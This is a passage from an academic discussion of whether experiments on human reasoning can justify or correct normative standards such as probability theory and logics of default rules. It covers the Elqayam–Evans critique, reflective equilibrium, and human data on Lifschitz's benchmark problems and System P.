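A critic may object that no result could show that people depart from probability theory if researchers may add whatever noise, prior or rival hypothesis makes people's answers consistent with it. The objection is fair for some uses of these models. With a noise rate chosen separately for each conjunction, a model could fit the data almost however often people commit the fallacy, much as freely chosen frequencies help the optimal data selection model fit people's choices among the four cards.

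But some predictions hold whatever a person's underlying probabilities are. One concerns the sum described earlier in which the noise cancels, so that people's estimates should average zero for any pair of events. In other sums, the noise should leave a fixed remainder. Probability theory requires that

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) = 0

If the noise rate is d for every judgment, people's average estimates should instead give d, because the sum adds two noisy terms and subtracts only one. Likewise,

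P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

should give 2d. With d at 0.1, the remainders are 0.1 and 0.2 for every pair of events, however probable the events are. A researcher can estimate d from one sum and use it to predict the other. Costello and Watts asked people about everyday events such as the weather, and found averages close to zero where the noise should cancel and clearly above zero where it should not.

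Passing these tests doesn't prove the noise account. If people gave every combination the average of its two parts, the sum in which noise cancels would also be zero. The other two sums would be 0.5 and 1, as the noise model predicts when the noise rate d is 0.5. The noise left in those two sums therefore has to match a rate measured separately, for example from people's estimates for events that never happen.

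These models also make predictions that can turn out false, as the noise account's did for the umbrella and the music lessons. If a researcher responded by choosing a new noise rate for each added detail, the account would lose the predictions that made it testable.

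## How facts about reasoning could support or undermine a norm

Some departures from a norm remain however researchers translate the task and the answer. For example, people who bet on the longer sequence of die rolls violate probability theory on any reading of the question. Either they are making a mistake or the norm is wrong, and Shultz suggested that psychological evidence could sometimes count against the norm. That would be an is-ought inference, from how people reason to how they should reason. In 1739–40 the philosopher David Hume pointed out that premises which only describe the world do not seem to imply anything about what ought to happen.

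### The case against using people's answers

Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, argue that psychologists should not use people's answers to choose between norms. Their argument is as follows:

- Most reasoning tasks have several rival norms.
- A researcher who wants to mark answers right or wrong has to choose one of them.
- People's answers are descriptive facts.
- Descriptive facts alone do not show what people ought to do.
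- So people's answers cannot settle which norm is right.

The selection task has rival norms, since logic and information theory can recommend different cards. Some tasks have no usual norm. In one, knights on an imaginary island always tell the truth and knaves always lie. An islander says, "I am a knave, and snow is black." If one false part makes a statement false, the speaker must be a knave, but most people say they can't tell. "I am a knave" is a version of the liar paradox, and logicians have many competing systems for handling such sentences.

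To show why facts are not enough, Elqayam and Evans give the example of someone who argues that people naturally fear heights and therefore should not fly. The argument becomes valid if she adds that people should act on their natural fears, but then she has to defend that premise. Philosophers have proposed exceptions to Hume's rule. John Searle, for example, argued that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, then Jones ought to pay. But people don't take on an obligation by answering a psychologist's question, as they do by making a promise. Elqayam and Evans note that nobody thinks is-ought inferences are always valid, so anyone who makes one has to show why it is an exception.

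Researchers can draw opposite norms from the same experiments. Oaksford and Chater's analysis of the selection task accounts for the cards that most people choose. In the 1990s Keith Stanovich and Richard West instead favored logic as the norm for this task, because the 10% to 20% of people who give the logical answer tend to be the most able. Researchers can't tell from the data alone whose choices should count as evidence for a norm.

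Elqayam and Evans want psychologists to stop evaluating people's answers against norms in basic research, though they accept norms in applied work such as treating problem gamblers. They would keep formal theories as descriptions of reasoning, just as linguists include "I don't know nothing" in the grammar of dialects whose speakers say it, even if schoolteachers consider it incorrect.

Marking answers right or wrong can also hide what people do. Suppose a researcher tells people that if it snows, the path will be icy, and asks them about four inferences. Two are valid: from snow to an icy path, and from a path that isn't icy to no snow. Two are invalid: from an icy path to snow, and from no snow to a path that isn't icy. Researchers often give a point for each valid inference a person accepts and each invalid one they reject. Someone who accepts all four and someone who rejects all four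 would both score 2 out of 4, although they answered every question differently.

### Defenses of norms in psychology

In a reply published with the article, Oaksford and Chater deny that they infer norms from behavior. They use John Anderson's method of comparing people's behavior with the best solution to a problem. For a given goal and environment, the best solution is a matter of fact, like the shortest route through a set of towns. If a prediction fails, they revise their assumptions about the goal or the environment, not the axioms of probability.

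Bayesians justify the probability axioms with Dutch book arguments, which show that someone who violates the axioms will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. In Baron's example, a person gives X a 60% chance of winning a competition and Y a 70% chance, although only one can win. By her own estimates, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket worth $1 if X wins, and 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket worth $1 if Y wins. Together, the tickets cost her $1.30 and pay at most $1. This argument does not depend on how people actually bet.

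Elqayam and Evans had reasons for reading Oaksford and Chater differently. In a 2007 book, Oaksford and Chater wrote that the standards of rationality suitable for explaining a behavior are "developed as part of" the explanation of the data. On a reading Hahn suggests, data can show which norm makes sense of what people are doing, for example that they treat the selection task as a problem about probabilities. Whether probability theory is a good norm is a separate question, with its own arguments. This seems the best defense of Oaksford and Chater, but it means that their experiments do not support probability theory as a norm.

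Waldmann, in *Neurath's ship*, argues that psychologists need norms even to describe some kinds of reasoning. When they ask people whether it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five, they want a moral judgment, not a preference, so they need some idea of what a moral judgment is. He recommends starting from a norm, dropping the parts that the data do not support, and adding influences that no norm would justify. For example, in one experiment he cites, people judged acts such as theft more harshly after a bitter drink. Elqayam and Evans answer that psychologists can describe the norms people follow without endorsing them. Either way, Waldmann's revisions would change only a description that began as a norm, not the norm itself, since nobody would conclude that a bitter drink ought to affect moral judgments.

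Stupple and Ball defend a more limited use of norms, which is to sort answers. A norm can be useful for this without being right. For example, most people accept arguments like "All dogs are animals, some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown", where the conclusion is true but does not follow. Stupple and Ball found that people who reject such arguments take longer than people who accept them, which suggests that those who reject them are thinking harder. Researchers could not have found this without sorting the answers by logical correctness. Elqayam and Evans accept such uses, provided that researchers do not assume that every correct answer comes from careful thought.

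In some tasks there is no real dispute about the norm. Girotto recalls an experiment in which people heard a list of 19 men and 20 women and judged that it contained more men. Their answer was wrong under any theory of counting. He says the same of people who bet on "A and B" instead of A. So researchers have to choose between norms only in some tasks, and they can still call some answers mistakes.

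### Preferring a description because it is rational

Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, object to an inference in the opposite direction, from ought to is. They accept using a norm to think of a model. But when a Bayesian model and a rival fit the data about equally well, they object to preferring the Bayesian one because it is rational. For instance, a 2003 paper on how people generalize from examples reported a modest advantage in fit and then added that, "more importantly", the Bayesian approach had a principled rational foundation.

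Crupi and Calzavarini also think researchers are too quick to call such models equally good. A model that predicted a result gains more support from it than one that researchers adjusted to fit it afterward. Oaksford and Chater, for example, adopted the rarity assumption after people's usual choices in the selection task were well known. Crupi and Calzavarini have a similar worry about the limits researchers assume in resource-rational analysis.

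A Bayesian might reply that evolution and learning tend to produce good solutions, so a rational model is more likely to be true than an irrational one that fits the data equally well. This argument is reasonable, but its premise about adaptation is a factual claim that needs evidence for the task in question. Without that evidence, the reasoning risks being circular. Researchers who choose the Bayesian description because Bayes' rule is the norm cannot then cite that description as evidence that human practice supports the rule.

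Crupi and Calzavarini recommend using Bayesian tools without assuming that people are rational. Their example is a theory that uses Bayesian measures of support to explain the conjunction fallacy, which violates probability theory. According to the theory, people commit the fallacy when the evidence supports the added detail. Researchers therefore predicted that people would sometimes judge "A and B" more probable than A and also more probable than B, if the evidence supported the combination but neither part alone. Experiments confirmed this prediction.

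### Reflective equilibrium

Elqayam and Evans keep facts and norms entirely separate, but Weinberg points out that they also reject the idea that people can know norms independently of experience. Elqayam and Evans therefore seem to have no way of justifying any norm unless some facts count as evidence for norms. To use facts as evidence, one has to add a premise that links them to a norm.

Nelson Goodman proposed the most influential premise of this kind in 1955. He argued that people justify rules of inference by comparing them with the particular inferences they accept, and justify particular inferences by comparing them with the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. The result of these adjustments is what John Rawls later called reflective equilibrium. As an argument for a norm, it goes like this:

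- After people have adjusted their rules and judgments to each other, they still accept rule R.
- Rules that people still accept after this process are justified.
- So R is justified.

Psychological data could help to establish that people do accept R after reflection. They may be most useful where no good norm exists yet. Douven gives the example of learning a conditional, such as "if it rains, the club will cancel the match". One simple rule is to eliminate the possibility that the sentence excludes, which is that it rains and the match goes ahead. Suppose that rain and cancellation are independent and each has a probability of 50%. The four combinations are then equally likely. Eliminating one leaves three, and it rains in only one of them, so the probability of rain falls from 50% to 33%. But learning the club's policy should not make rain less likely. Someone who is surer of this judgment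 than of the rule will reject the rule. Data on whether other people agree could show whether the judgment is a personal quirk. Douven noted in 2011 that psychologists had not yet studied how people revise their beliefs in such cases.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a much stronger conclusion in 1981, that no experiment could show people's underlying rules of reasoning to be bad. He argued that a psychologist describes people's underlying ability to reason by collecting the inferences they accept and looking for the simplest rules that cover most of them. A philosopher who wants to know which rules are justified does the same, so the two must arrive at the same rules. Cohen allowed that people can still make slips when they apply the rules.

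Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett published the main objection to Goodman's account in 1980, using the gambler's fallacy. After a run of heads, many people believe that tails is due. A person could make this judgment in each case and also accept the general rule that a run becomes more likely to end as it gets longer. Her rule and judgments would agree, so the gambler's fallacy would be justified for her on Goodman's account.

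She could even cite a true statement that seems to support her. Sun and Wang note that streaks occur as often as other patterns of the same length but take longer to appear for the first time. With a fair coin, it takes an average of 4 tosses to get a head followed by a tail, but 6 to get two heads in a row. After a head, someone waiting for a tail still needs only one tail if another head comes up, whereas someone waiting for a second head has to start again if a tail comes up. Tails is still no more likely than heads on the next toss.

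A defender of reflective equilibrium can require the gambler to consider more, such as the argument that a coin has no memory, or a long record of tosses. She would then probably abandon her rule. But the argument or the record shows that the rule is bad whether or not she abandons it. Stich and Nisbett suggested relying on the reflective equilibrium of experts instead, which leaves the problem of deciding who the experts are. Buckwalter and Stich add that people may reason with two systems, one of which depends heavily on teaching and culture. If so, different people could reach different equilibria, and Cohen would have to call all of them justified.

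Reflective equilibrium is more convincing as a test of a proposed norm than as a definition of a correct one. A widely shared judgment about a case is some evidence against a rule that conflicts with it, but a good argument can outweigh that judgment, as it does for the gambler.

### Agreement among the more able

Stanovich and West had a way of deciding whose answers should count. They relied on a principle that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had proposed in 1974, that people accept a sound norm more readily the better they understand it. Their argument was:

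- The better people understand a task, the more likely they are to accept the right norm for it.
- More able people, and people who have heard the arguments on both sides, understand the task better.
- These people tend to favor norm N.
- So N is probably the right norm for the task.

In 1999 Stanovich and West tested the principle in two ways. They examined whether people with greater cognitive ability, or a stronger inclination to reflect, gave the standard answers more often. They also showed people arguments for and against the standard answer, then gave them the problem again to see which way their answers moved. The results varied from problem to problem. In *Who Is Rational?*, published the same year, Stanovich used individual differences to assess other explanations of people's errors, such as carelessness, misunderstanding, limited mental capacity and the researcher's choice of the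 wrong norm. These explained some but not all departures from the norms.

Schooling could produce the same pattern. Suppose 40 of 100 high-scoring students have taken a logic course, compared with 10 of 100 low-scoring students. Whatever their scores, half of the students who took the course give the logical answer to the selection task, and 10% of the others do. Then 26 of the high scorers give the logical answer (20 + 6), but only 14 of the low scorers do (5 + 9). More able students seem to prefer the logical answer, although students with the same training are equally likely to give it. Agreement with a norm that people learned in class is not independent evidence for that norm. Researchers would have to compare students with the same training, or teach everyone the rival norms equally well, to avoid this problem.

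More able students may also be better at working out what the experimenter means. If they choose the A and the 7 because they realize that the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, their choices help show how to interpret the task, but don't show that logic is a better norm than probability theory for someone who takes the cards to be a sample.

Showing people the arguments avoids some of these difficulties, but people agree too easily. In a 1976 experiment that Elqayam and Evans describe, experimenters told each participant that one of several wrong answers to the selection task was correct, and every participant agreed. Agreement therefore means little unless people have heard equally good cases for the competing answers, as in the 1999 study.

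Stanovich responds that people often endorse the norms they have violated. For example, people commonly err by matching their predictions to frequencies, such as predicting red 70% of the time when a light is red 70% of the time. Like betting on a single sample, this is less accurate than always choosing the likelier outcome. In a 2009 study, people who had matched frequencies rated the other strategy as better once the researchers described it. Their agreement is reassuring, but we can work out which strategy is better without it. Agreement would matter more where we can't work out the answer independently, but there it is harder to tell whether people are recognizing a good norm or just accepting a persuasive explanation.

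In *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2001) saw little evidence that anyone could successfully use the principle to decide between norms. Stanovich and West later stopped using it for that purpose, and in 2008 they reported that several biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. For those biases, comparing more and less able people gives no reason to prefer one answer over another.

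### Human limits

People can't follow every norm that a mathematician can write down. The principle that "ought implies can" seems to turn this into an argument against some norms:

- People ought to follow a norm only if they can.
- People cannot follow norm N.
- So it is false that people ought to follow N.

Quintelier and Fessler defend arguments of this form, as long as researchers state the linking principle. They compare these arguments to ones in ethics, where evidence that people cannot act morally without emotion has led philosophers to reject theories that require this. Nickerson goes further and says that a norm for a creature without human limits is not a norm for humans.

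The hardest premise to establish is that people cannot follow the norm, because an ability can depend on the format of the problem, on training and on being able to write things down. Students solved far more Bayesian problems when Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave them counts instead of probabilities, and Girotto cites studies in which children of about five solved simple problems of this type. Spurrett remarks that, except in a few vague ways, nobody knows which kinds of reasoning people definitely cannot do. The intractability proofs are more precise, but they concern the worst case, which a doctor, for example, may never encounter.

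Even if people cannot follow a norm, it may still determine which answers are right. A doctor who has never learned Bayes' rule and has ten seconds to answer may be unable to work out that a woman with a positive mammogram has a 7.8% chance of cancer. It would be unfair to blame the doctor for saying 75%, but that answer is still wrong, and a patient who relies on it may choose the wrong treatment. The principle that "ought implies can" is plausible as a limit on blame, but much less plausible as a limit on which answers are correct.

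A reasoner's limits do affect what advice to give. In the earlier example, three findings always occur together. A doctor who cannot keep track of how findings are related, and who treats all three as independent, will reach 85% instead of the correct 7.8%. If she uses only one of them, she will get exactly the right answer. "Use all your evidence" is therefore bad advice for her, although it is good advice for an ideal reasoner. But we know that the shortcut is better only because we compared both results with the answer from probability theory. In this example, the norm that suits her limits depends on the ideal norm and does not replace it.

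Philosophers disagree about how closely the two are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the term for descriptive, normative and prescriptive accounts of rationality under limits. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that the ideal of coherent probabilities matters even to people who can never reach it, because approaching it in the right way brings them more of its benefits. In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), David Thorstad concentrates on how people with limited abilities should inquire, and separates this from which beliefs are rational. On his view, someone can inquire rationally and still end up with an irrational belief. That would explain how the doctor could be right to use a quick method even when it gives her the wrong probability.

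Facts about human limits can support new norms for how to inquire, how long to think and which shortcuts to use, but they give much weaker grounds for changing the norm that determines the correct answer.

### Success

Schurz thinks that rules of reasoning need a justification, and that the main one is how well they lead to true beliefs and away from false ones. He avoids Hume's problem by starting from a goal that most people already accept:

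- People ought to seek true beliefs and avoid false ones.
- In a given environment, rule R does this better than the alternatives.
- So people in that environment ought to use R.

Data can support the claim that one rule of reasoning does better than another. How many people use each rule is irrelevant, since a rule that nobody has tried could do better than a popular one. For example, a long record of coin tosses would count against the gambler's fallacy, however many people believed it, because tails would follow only about half of all runs of heads.

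We can measure success in the mammography problem with a penalty equal to the square of the distance between a doctor's stated probability and the truth, counting cancer as 1 and no cancer as 0. A doctor who says 80% incurs a penalty of 0.04 if the woman has cancer and 0.64 if she does not. The table compares the average penalties of a doctor who follows Bayes' rule and one who ignores the base rate and always says 80%. The averages are for women who test positive, in one population where cancer is rare and another where half the women have it.

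| Women with cancer | Bayesian answer | Average penalty, Bayesian answer | Average penalty, always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8% | 0.072 | 0.593 |
| 50% | 89% | 0.096 | 0.104 |

Evidence that a rule works in one environment supports using it only in similar environments. Ignoring the base rate, for example, does serious harm in the first population but almost none in the second. A doctor who had worked only with the second population might have good evidence that ignoring the base rate works there, but that evidence would not justify ignoring it in routine screening.

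The measure of success also matters. If the penalty were the distance itself instead of its square, the Bayesian answer in the first population would have an average penalty of 0.143, while always answering 0% would have an average penalty of 0.078. By that measure, doctors should tell every woman with a positive test that she certainly does not have cancer. Statisticians avoid such results by using "proper" scoring rules, which give the best expected score to someone who states the probability she believes. That requirement is sensible, but choosing it is a decision about what to value, which data on doctors' performance could not have settled.

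Elqayam and Evans object to the goal itself, arguing that the mind represents the world only as accurately as its purposes require. Some snakes can sense infrared light because they hunt at night, while people cannot and mostly do not need to. People forget most events quickly, which helps them find the recent ones they need. Schurz can accept this, since he also lists simplicity and efficiency among the goals of reasoning. But then someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, and two people who weigh these differently could choose different rules given the same data.

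Despite these difficulties, success is the most convincing of the proposed links between facts and norms. It doesn't make popular mistakes correct, and people who disagree about a rule can often agree on how to test it. However, data usually support a rule only for a particular environment. General claims, such as that Bayes' rule gives the best long-run accuracy, rest on mathematical proofs, and Douven notes that such proofs imply a norm only for someone who aims for long-run accuracy. Schurz uses success to argue that logics of default rules can serve people better than classical logic, so data on how people use default rules may help to choose among these logics.

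### Questions to ask

When someone claims that data on human reasoning should change a norm, it helps to ask:

- What premise connects the data with the norm? "Most people reason this way" is not enough.
- Were people answering the question that the norm is about? If not, the data may call for a different translation of the task and leave the norm alone.
- Would the same argument justify the gambler's fallacy, if enough people accepted it on reflection?
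- Had the people who agreed with the norm learned it at school, or heard only one side of the argument?
- If the claim is that people cannot follow the norm, could they do so with more time, training or a different format?
- If the claim is that another rule works better, in which environment does it do so, and by what measure?
- Did researchers favor their description of people's reasoning because it matched the norm? If so, it cannot also be evidence for the norm.
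- Would the change affect which answers are correct, or only the advice on how to reach them?

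## Using people's answers to correct a logic of default rules

Logics of default rules are a good test of whether human data can correct a norm, because their inventors never agreed on a standard of correctness. The premises of a default inference make its conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, so a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false doesn't refute the inference the way it would in classical logic.

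The logics also yield different conclusions from the same premises. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has either flu or a cold, and that each normally causes a cough. She would expect a cough. Raymond Reiter's default logic, one of the best known, does not yield this conclusion. Its rules apply only when the reasoner has established their conditions, and the doctor does not know which illness the patient has. *Axiomatic Aspects of Default Inference* mentions this failure to reason by cases as one of the logic's known anomalies.

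Logicians agreed that people are good at default reasoning, and this was a main reason for studying it. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, call human beings "astoundingly good" at drawing useful conclusions from information that is often irrelevant or wrong. If human skill is a reason for building these logics, people's answers might also show which logic is right.

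### The benchmark problems

In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 problems together with the answers that researchers generally accepted. Every future logic of default rules was supposed to give these answers. The first problem has three premises:

- Blocks A and B are heavy.
- Heavy blocks are normally located on this table.
- A is not on this table.

The agreed answer is that B is on this table, because the rule covers B and nothing in the premises marks B as an exception. A is an exception, but that is supposed to make no difference to B. The second problem adds that B is red, which is also supposed to make no difference. The third adds a second rule, that heavy blocks are normally red. B is not red, so each block breaks one rule, and the agreed answer is that each still follows the other. In the fourth problem, we are told only that A might be an exception.

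Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, gave these four problems to 80 psychology students as everyday stories. In one story, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench. The students wrote down where it would be reasonable to think the Black & Decker drill was. The instructions said that there were no right or wrong answers and that "can't tell" was acceptable.

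Students gave the agreed answer 58.5% of the time. In 10% of cases they said the second object was wherever the exception was, in 17.6% they said they couldn't tell, and in 13.9% they gave some other answer. Each student saw every problem in two versions, one of which listed things the two objects had in common. Some students learned where the exception was, and others learned only that it was not in its usual place.

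| What students learned | Agreed answer | Same as the exception | Other | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the exception was not | 76% | 5% | 4.5% | 14% |
| Where the exception was not, plus similarities | 52.5% | 6% | 23% | 18.5% |
| Where the exception was | 60.5% | 9% | 9% | 21.5% |
| Where the exception was, plus similarities | 45% | 19.5% | 19% | 16.5% |

According to nearly all the formal theories of the time, the four rows should be the same, so the differences between them challenge those theories. A researcher who simply adopted the majority's answer would have kept the benchmarks as they were, because the agreed answer was the most common one in every row.

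The third problem, in which each object breaks a rule, produced the fewest agreed answers. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people who find an object unusual in one way expect it to be unusual in others. Half of the experimental conditions asked what a robot should conclude, instead of what the student would. On the third problem, 27.5% of answers for the robot were "can't tell", compared with 15% of the answers students gave for themselves. Anyone using human data to correct a logic for machines would have to decide which set of answers to use.

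### When one exception bears on another

By the benchmark standard, students who took the similarities into account were making a mistake, but some of the similarities were good evidence. In one story, two companies had submitted bids. Bids are normally in the department head's office, but one of these bids was not there. The students who read about similarities learned that both bids had arrived two hours after the deadline. Lateness might explain why the first bid was missing, in which case the second might be missing too.

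Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, therefore compared similarities that could explain the exception with similarities that could not. In one of their stories, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a reading room at the Department of Medicine. Students were asked where to find *Drug Developments*. A third of the 69 students were told nothing about what the two journals had in common. Another third were told that both had light-blue covers, came out monthly and were published in Canada. The rest were told that both were expensive, that copies of both had been stolen, and that medical students consulted them daily. The three groups applied the rule 70%, 54% and 45% of the time. "Can't tell" made up 7% of answers in the first group and 21% in the third.

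Probability theory supports the third group's caution. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the university keeps all its often-stolen journals in the reading room, and that otherwise each journal has an independent 5% chance of being there. Before the student learns where either journal is, the chance that *Drug Developments* is in the library is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance that *Cardiac News* is in the reading room is 9.75%, and the chance that it is there while *Drug Developments* is in the library is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 4.5%. Once she learns that *Cardiac News* is in the reading room, the chance that *Drug Developments* is in the library falls to 4.5 / 9.75, or about 46%. If exceptions never had a common cause, learning this would not change the chance.

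The benchmark answer to the first problem therefore assumes that exceptions are independent of each other, which may be true of blocks but is often false of bids and journals. But the drop from 70% to 54% looks like an error unless students saw some relevance in details like the color of the covers, which Elio and Pelletier admit is possible.

They propose that a reasoner should first try to explain why the rule failed for the known exception, and then ask whether the explanation also applies to the new case. This is a sensible addition to a default logic because exceptions often share a cause. Students' answers drew attention to the addition, but the reason for adopting it would hold even if no student had noticed.

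The same paper reports that people also consider how uniform a category is. Another 64 students read short articles about categories and their exceptions, then judged a member the article had not mentioned. In one article, most trees in a subclass of conifers had sweet sap, and one species had bitter sap. For natural categories like this, about 70% of students applied the subclass's rule to the unmentioned species. For man-made categories, such as medieval musical instruments, 69% did so if the article omitted the number of members in each class, but fewer than half did if it included the numbers. Perhaps seeing the numbers reminded students that man-made things vary, though Elio and Pelletier could not explain the whole pattern of answers.

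### Conflicting rules

Default rules can form chains. *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems* (Ford, 2005) describes an experiment in which 19 students learned that invented creatures called trendors are usually green animals and that green animals are usually found on cliffs. Seventeen concluded that a trendor named Stordy was likely to be found on cliffs, as default logics imply. *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning* (Hewson and Vogel, 1994) also reports that people accept such chains, at least to a limited extent.

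Conflicts between rules cause more trouble. The standard example is a penguin called Tweety. Every penguin is a bird, and birds normally fly, but penguins normally don't.

Under the specificity principle, a rule about a subclass takes priority over a rule about the larger class, so logicians conclude that Tweety the penguin does not fly even though birds generally do. Ford objects that this example proves little about how people reason, because everyone already knows that penguins don't fly. When she and a colleague replaced the penguins with invented plants and animals, only 7 of 19 students gave the expected answer in one study and 2 of 12 in another. Hewson and Vogel similarly found that the more specific rule tended to leave people undecided instead of overriding the general one.

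The logicians' answer is correct in this case, although most of the students did not give it. Suppose that 95% of penguins do not fly. Since all penguins are birds, someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin learns nothing from being told that Tweety is a bird. The probability that Tweety does not fly is therefore still 95%, however many other birds fly.

The students' explanations also show that their answers are a poor guide to correcting the logic. Some counted the routes to each conclusion and included routes that did not exist. Some preferred whichever side contained the word "all", and in a later study some chose the rule about the larger group. Others forgot a premise until Ford asked about it.

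A minority reasoned well, though not by the specificity principle. They noticed that the route from penguins through birds to flying is weak, because every penguin could be one of the birds that don't fly. The direct rule about penguins doesn't have this weakness. Ford tested for this insight with questions like this one: if all of Jim's friends are Tom's friends, and Tom's friends are usually Fred's friends, could it be that none of Jim's friends are Fred's friends? The answer is yes, but only 4 of 17 undergraduates answered both this question and a companion question correctly, compared with 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics. People who got both right consistently judged conflicts between rules by the strength of each route.

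Ford used this idea to build a formal system called System LS, for "logical strength". It can resolve some conflicts where the specificity principle gives no answer because neither class is a subclass of the other. Human reasoning inspired the system, but Ford chose which reasoning to copy by checking whether it was logically justified. Copying the most common answers would have produced a different system.

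In another benchmark, Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not. Logicians agree that these premises don't settle whether a Republican Quaker is a pacifist. In Elio and Pelletier's 1993 pilot study, half of the students answered anyway, split evenly between yes and no. Probability theory again supports the logicians. If there are 1,000 Quakers and 1,000 Republicans but only ten people who are both, then all ten could be pacifists or none could, and both rules would still hold for about 99% of the people they cover.

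### System P

Each benchmark is a single problem. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor looked instead for general rules that any reasonable default logic should obey. Their central set of rules is called System P. In the table, A → B means "if A, normally B".

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A → A | If A is true, one may expect A |
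| Left logical equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent and A → C, then B → C | Rewording a condition changes nothing |
| Right weakening | If A → B and B logically implies C, then A → C | One may expect whatever follows logically from something one expects |
| And | If A → B and A → C, then A → (B and C) | One may expect two expected things together |
| Or | If A → C and B → C, then (A or B) → C | If either condition would lead one to expect C, so does knowing that at least one of them holds |
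| Cautious Monotony | If A → B and A → C, then (A and B) → C | Learning something expected doesn't cancel other expectations |

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Cautious Monotony keeps this property only for premises that the reasoner already expected. For example, if lawyers normally have large incomes and normally do not dye their hair red, then lawyers with large incomes normally do not dye their hair red. The rule also yields the answer about Tweety. Penguins are normally birds and normally do not fly, so something that is both a penguin and a bird normally does not fly. We cannot use the rule to conclude that penguins fly because birds do, since birds are not normally penguins.

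A stronger rule, Rational Monotony, is not part of System P:

If A → C, and it is not the case that A → not-B, then (A and B) → C

This rule lets a reasoner keep her conclusions when she learns something new, unless she expected it to be false. If lawyers normally have large incomes, and it is not true that lawyers normally don't speak Italian, then lawyers who speak Italian normally have large incomes. The second benchmark shows why logicians wanted such a rule. System P alone does not yield "red heavy blocks are normally on the table" from "heavy blocks are normally on the table", because there is no premise that heavy blocks are normally red. Rational Monotony does yield it, unless the reasoner thinks that heavy blocks are normally not red.

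Logicians still treat System P as a reference point. *On the Complexity and Properties of Preferential Propositional Dependence Logic* (2025) calls System P the "conservative core" of nonmonotonic reasoning and proves that the logic it studies violates the Or rule.

### Testing System P on people

*Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference* (Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste, 2000) tested whether people's beliefs follow these rules. 88 psychology students in Toulouse, none with training in logic, answered questions about strangers picked at random from a phone book. For instance, they rated how possible it was that a certain person was a lawyer with a large income, and how possible it was that the person was a lawyer without one. They marked a point on an undivided line from "not at all possible" to "entirely possible", or circled part of the line if they were unsure.

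Following possibility theory, the researchers counted a student as accepting "lawyers normally have large incomes" if the student rated the first combination as more possible than the second. They counted a rule as satisfied if there was a statistically significant positive association between students' accepting its premises and accepting its conclusion.

All six rules for which the researchers could calculate an association passed. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the figures were .55 for And, .49 for Or, .36 for Rational Monotony, .29 for Cautious Monotony and .22 for right weakening. Cut, which follows from the rules of System P, scored .32. At least two of the six rules in the table remained untested. The researchers did not test reflexivity. They tried to test left logical equivalence with "vegetarian" and "not eating meat", but could not calculate an association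 because no student accepted both the premises and the conclusion.

A significant association between accepting the premises and accepting the conclusion is a weak criterion for Cautious Monotony, which requires everyone who accepts the premises to accept the conclusion. Suppose 40 of the 88 students accepted the premises, and 24 of those 40 and 15 of the other 48 accepted the conclusion. The association would be .29, the same as the published figure, although 40% of those who accepted the premises broke the rule. The criterion is also too strict in one respect, because it counts people who reject the premises but accept the conclusion as evidence against the rule, even though the rule doesn't apply to them. The researchers knew this and chose the criterion to make the test harder to pass.

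The students also did not have to infer anything, because they rated combinations of traits they already had opinions about. Someone could believe that rich lawyers rarely dye their hair red without deriving it from the other two beliefs. The study is reasonable evidence that people's beliefs about what is normal tend to agree with System P, but weak evidence that people reason by its rules.

Da Silva Neves and colleagues hoped that such results could also help artificial intelligence researchers, whose "mathematical intuitions could gain or lose support". The two monotony rules would be natural candidates for this, because one is widely accepted and the other is disputed. But both passed, so the experiment gave no reason to accept one and reject the other.

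### The case for letting people decide

Renée Elio, a computer scientist, and Francis Jeffry Pelletier, a philosopher, drew a more radical conclusion from their experiments. In *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default* (Pelletier and Elio 1997), they pointed out that researchers appealed to human skill to justify default logics, then ignored human data and relied on their own intuitions about what follows. In Ford's summary of their view, deductive reasoning has an "external standard of correctness" but default reasoning does not, so what ordinary people as a whole conclude should define the correct answers. Pelletier and Elio were still defending this position in 2005. It is a form of psychologism, the view that logic depends in some important way on facts about human psychology.

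They have a good case against relying on researchers' intuitions. A logician may not notice that a word like "fly" can mean flapping wings or traveling by plane, or may assume she knows what people mean by "normally". Researchers' intuitions also conflict, and newer work still depends on them. For instance, *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) makes a sentence provable when the evidence for it "sufficiently outweighs" the evidence against it, and what counts as sufficient depends partly on the intuition being modeled.

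It doesn't follow that the majority's answers should replace the logicians' judgments. *Evaluating Defaults* argues that default rules need an independent measure of validity, because nonmonotonic logic is normative in the same way as other logics. Ford adds that people don't necessarily reason well just because they easily reach conclusions and later withdraw them. They may just be happy to guess until they're proved wrong.

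Psychologism about default reasoning therefore depends on the premise that no independent standard exists. If one exists, people's answers are evidence about people, and the standard determines whether those answers are right. Pelletier and Elio base the standard on the answers ordinary people actually give, whereas a defender of reflective equilibrium would let people revise their answers after hearing objections. This makes Pelletier and Elio's position more vulnerable to the results on Tweety.

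### Probability as an independent standard

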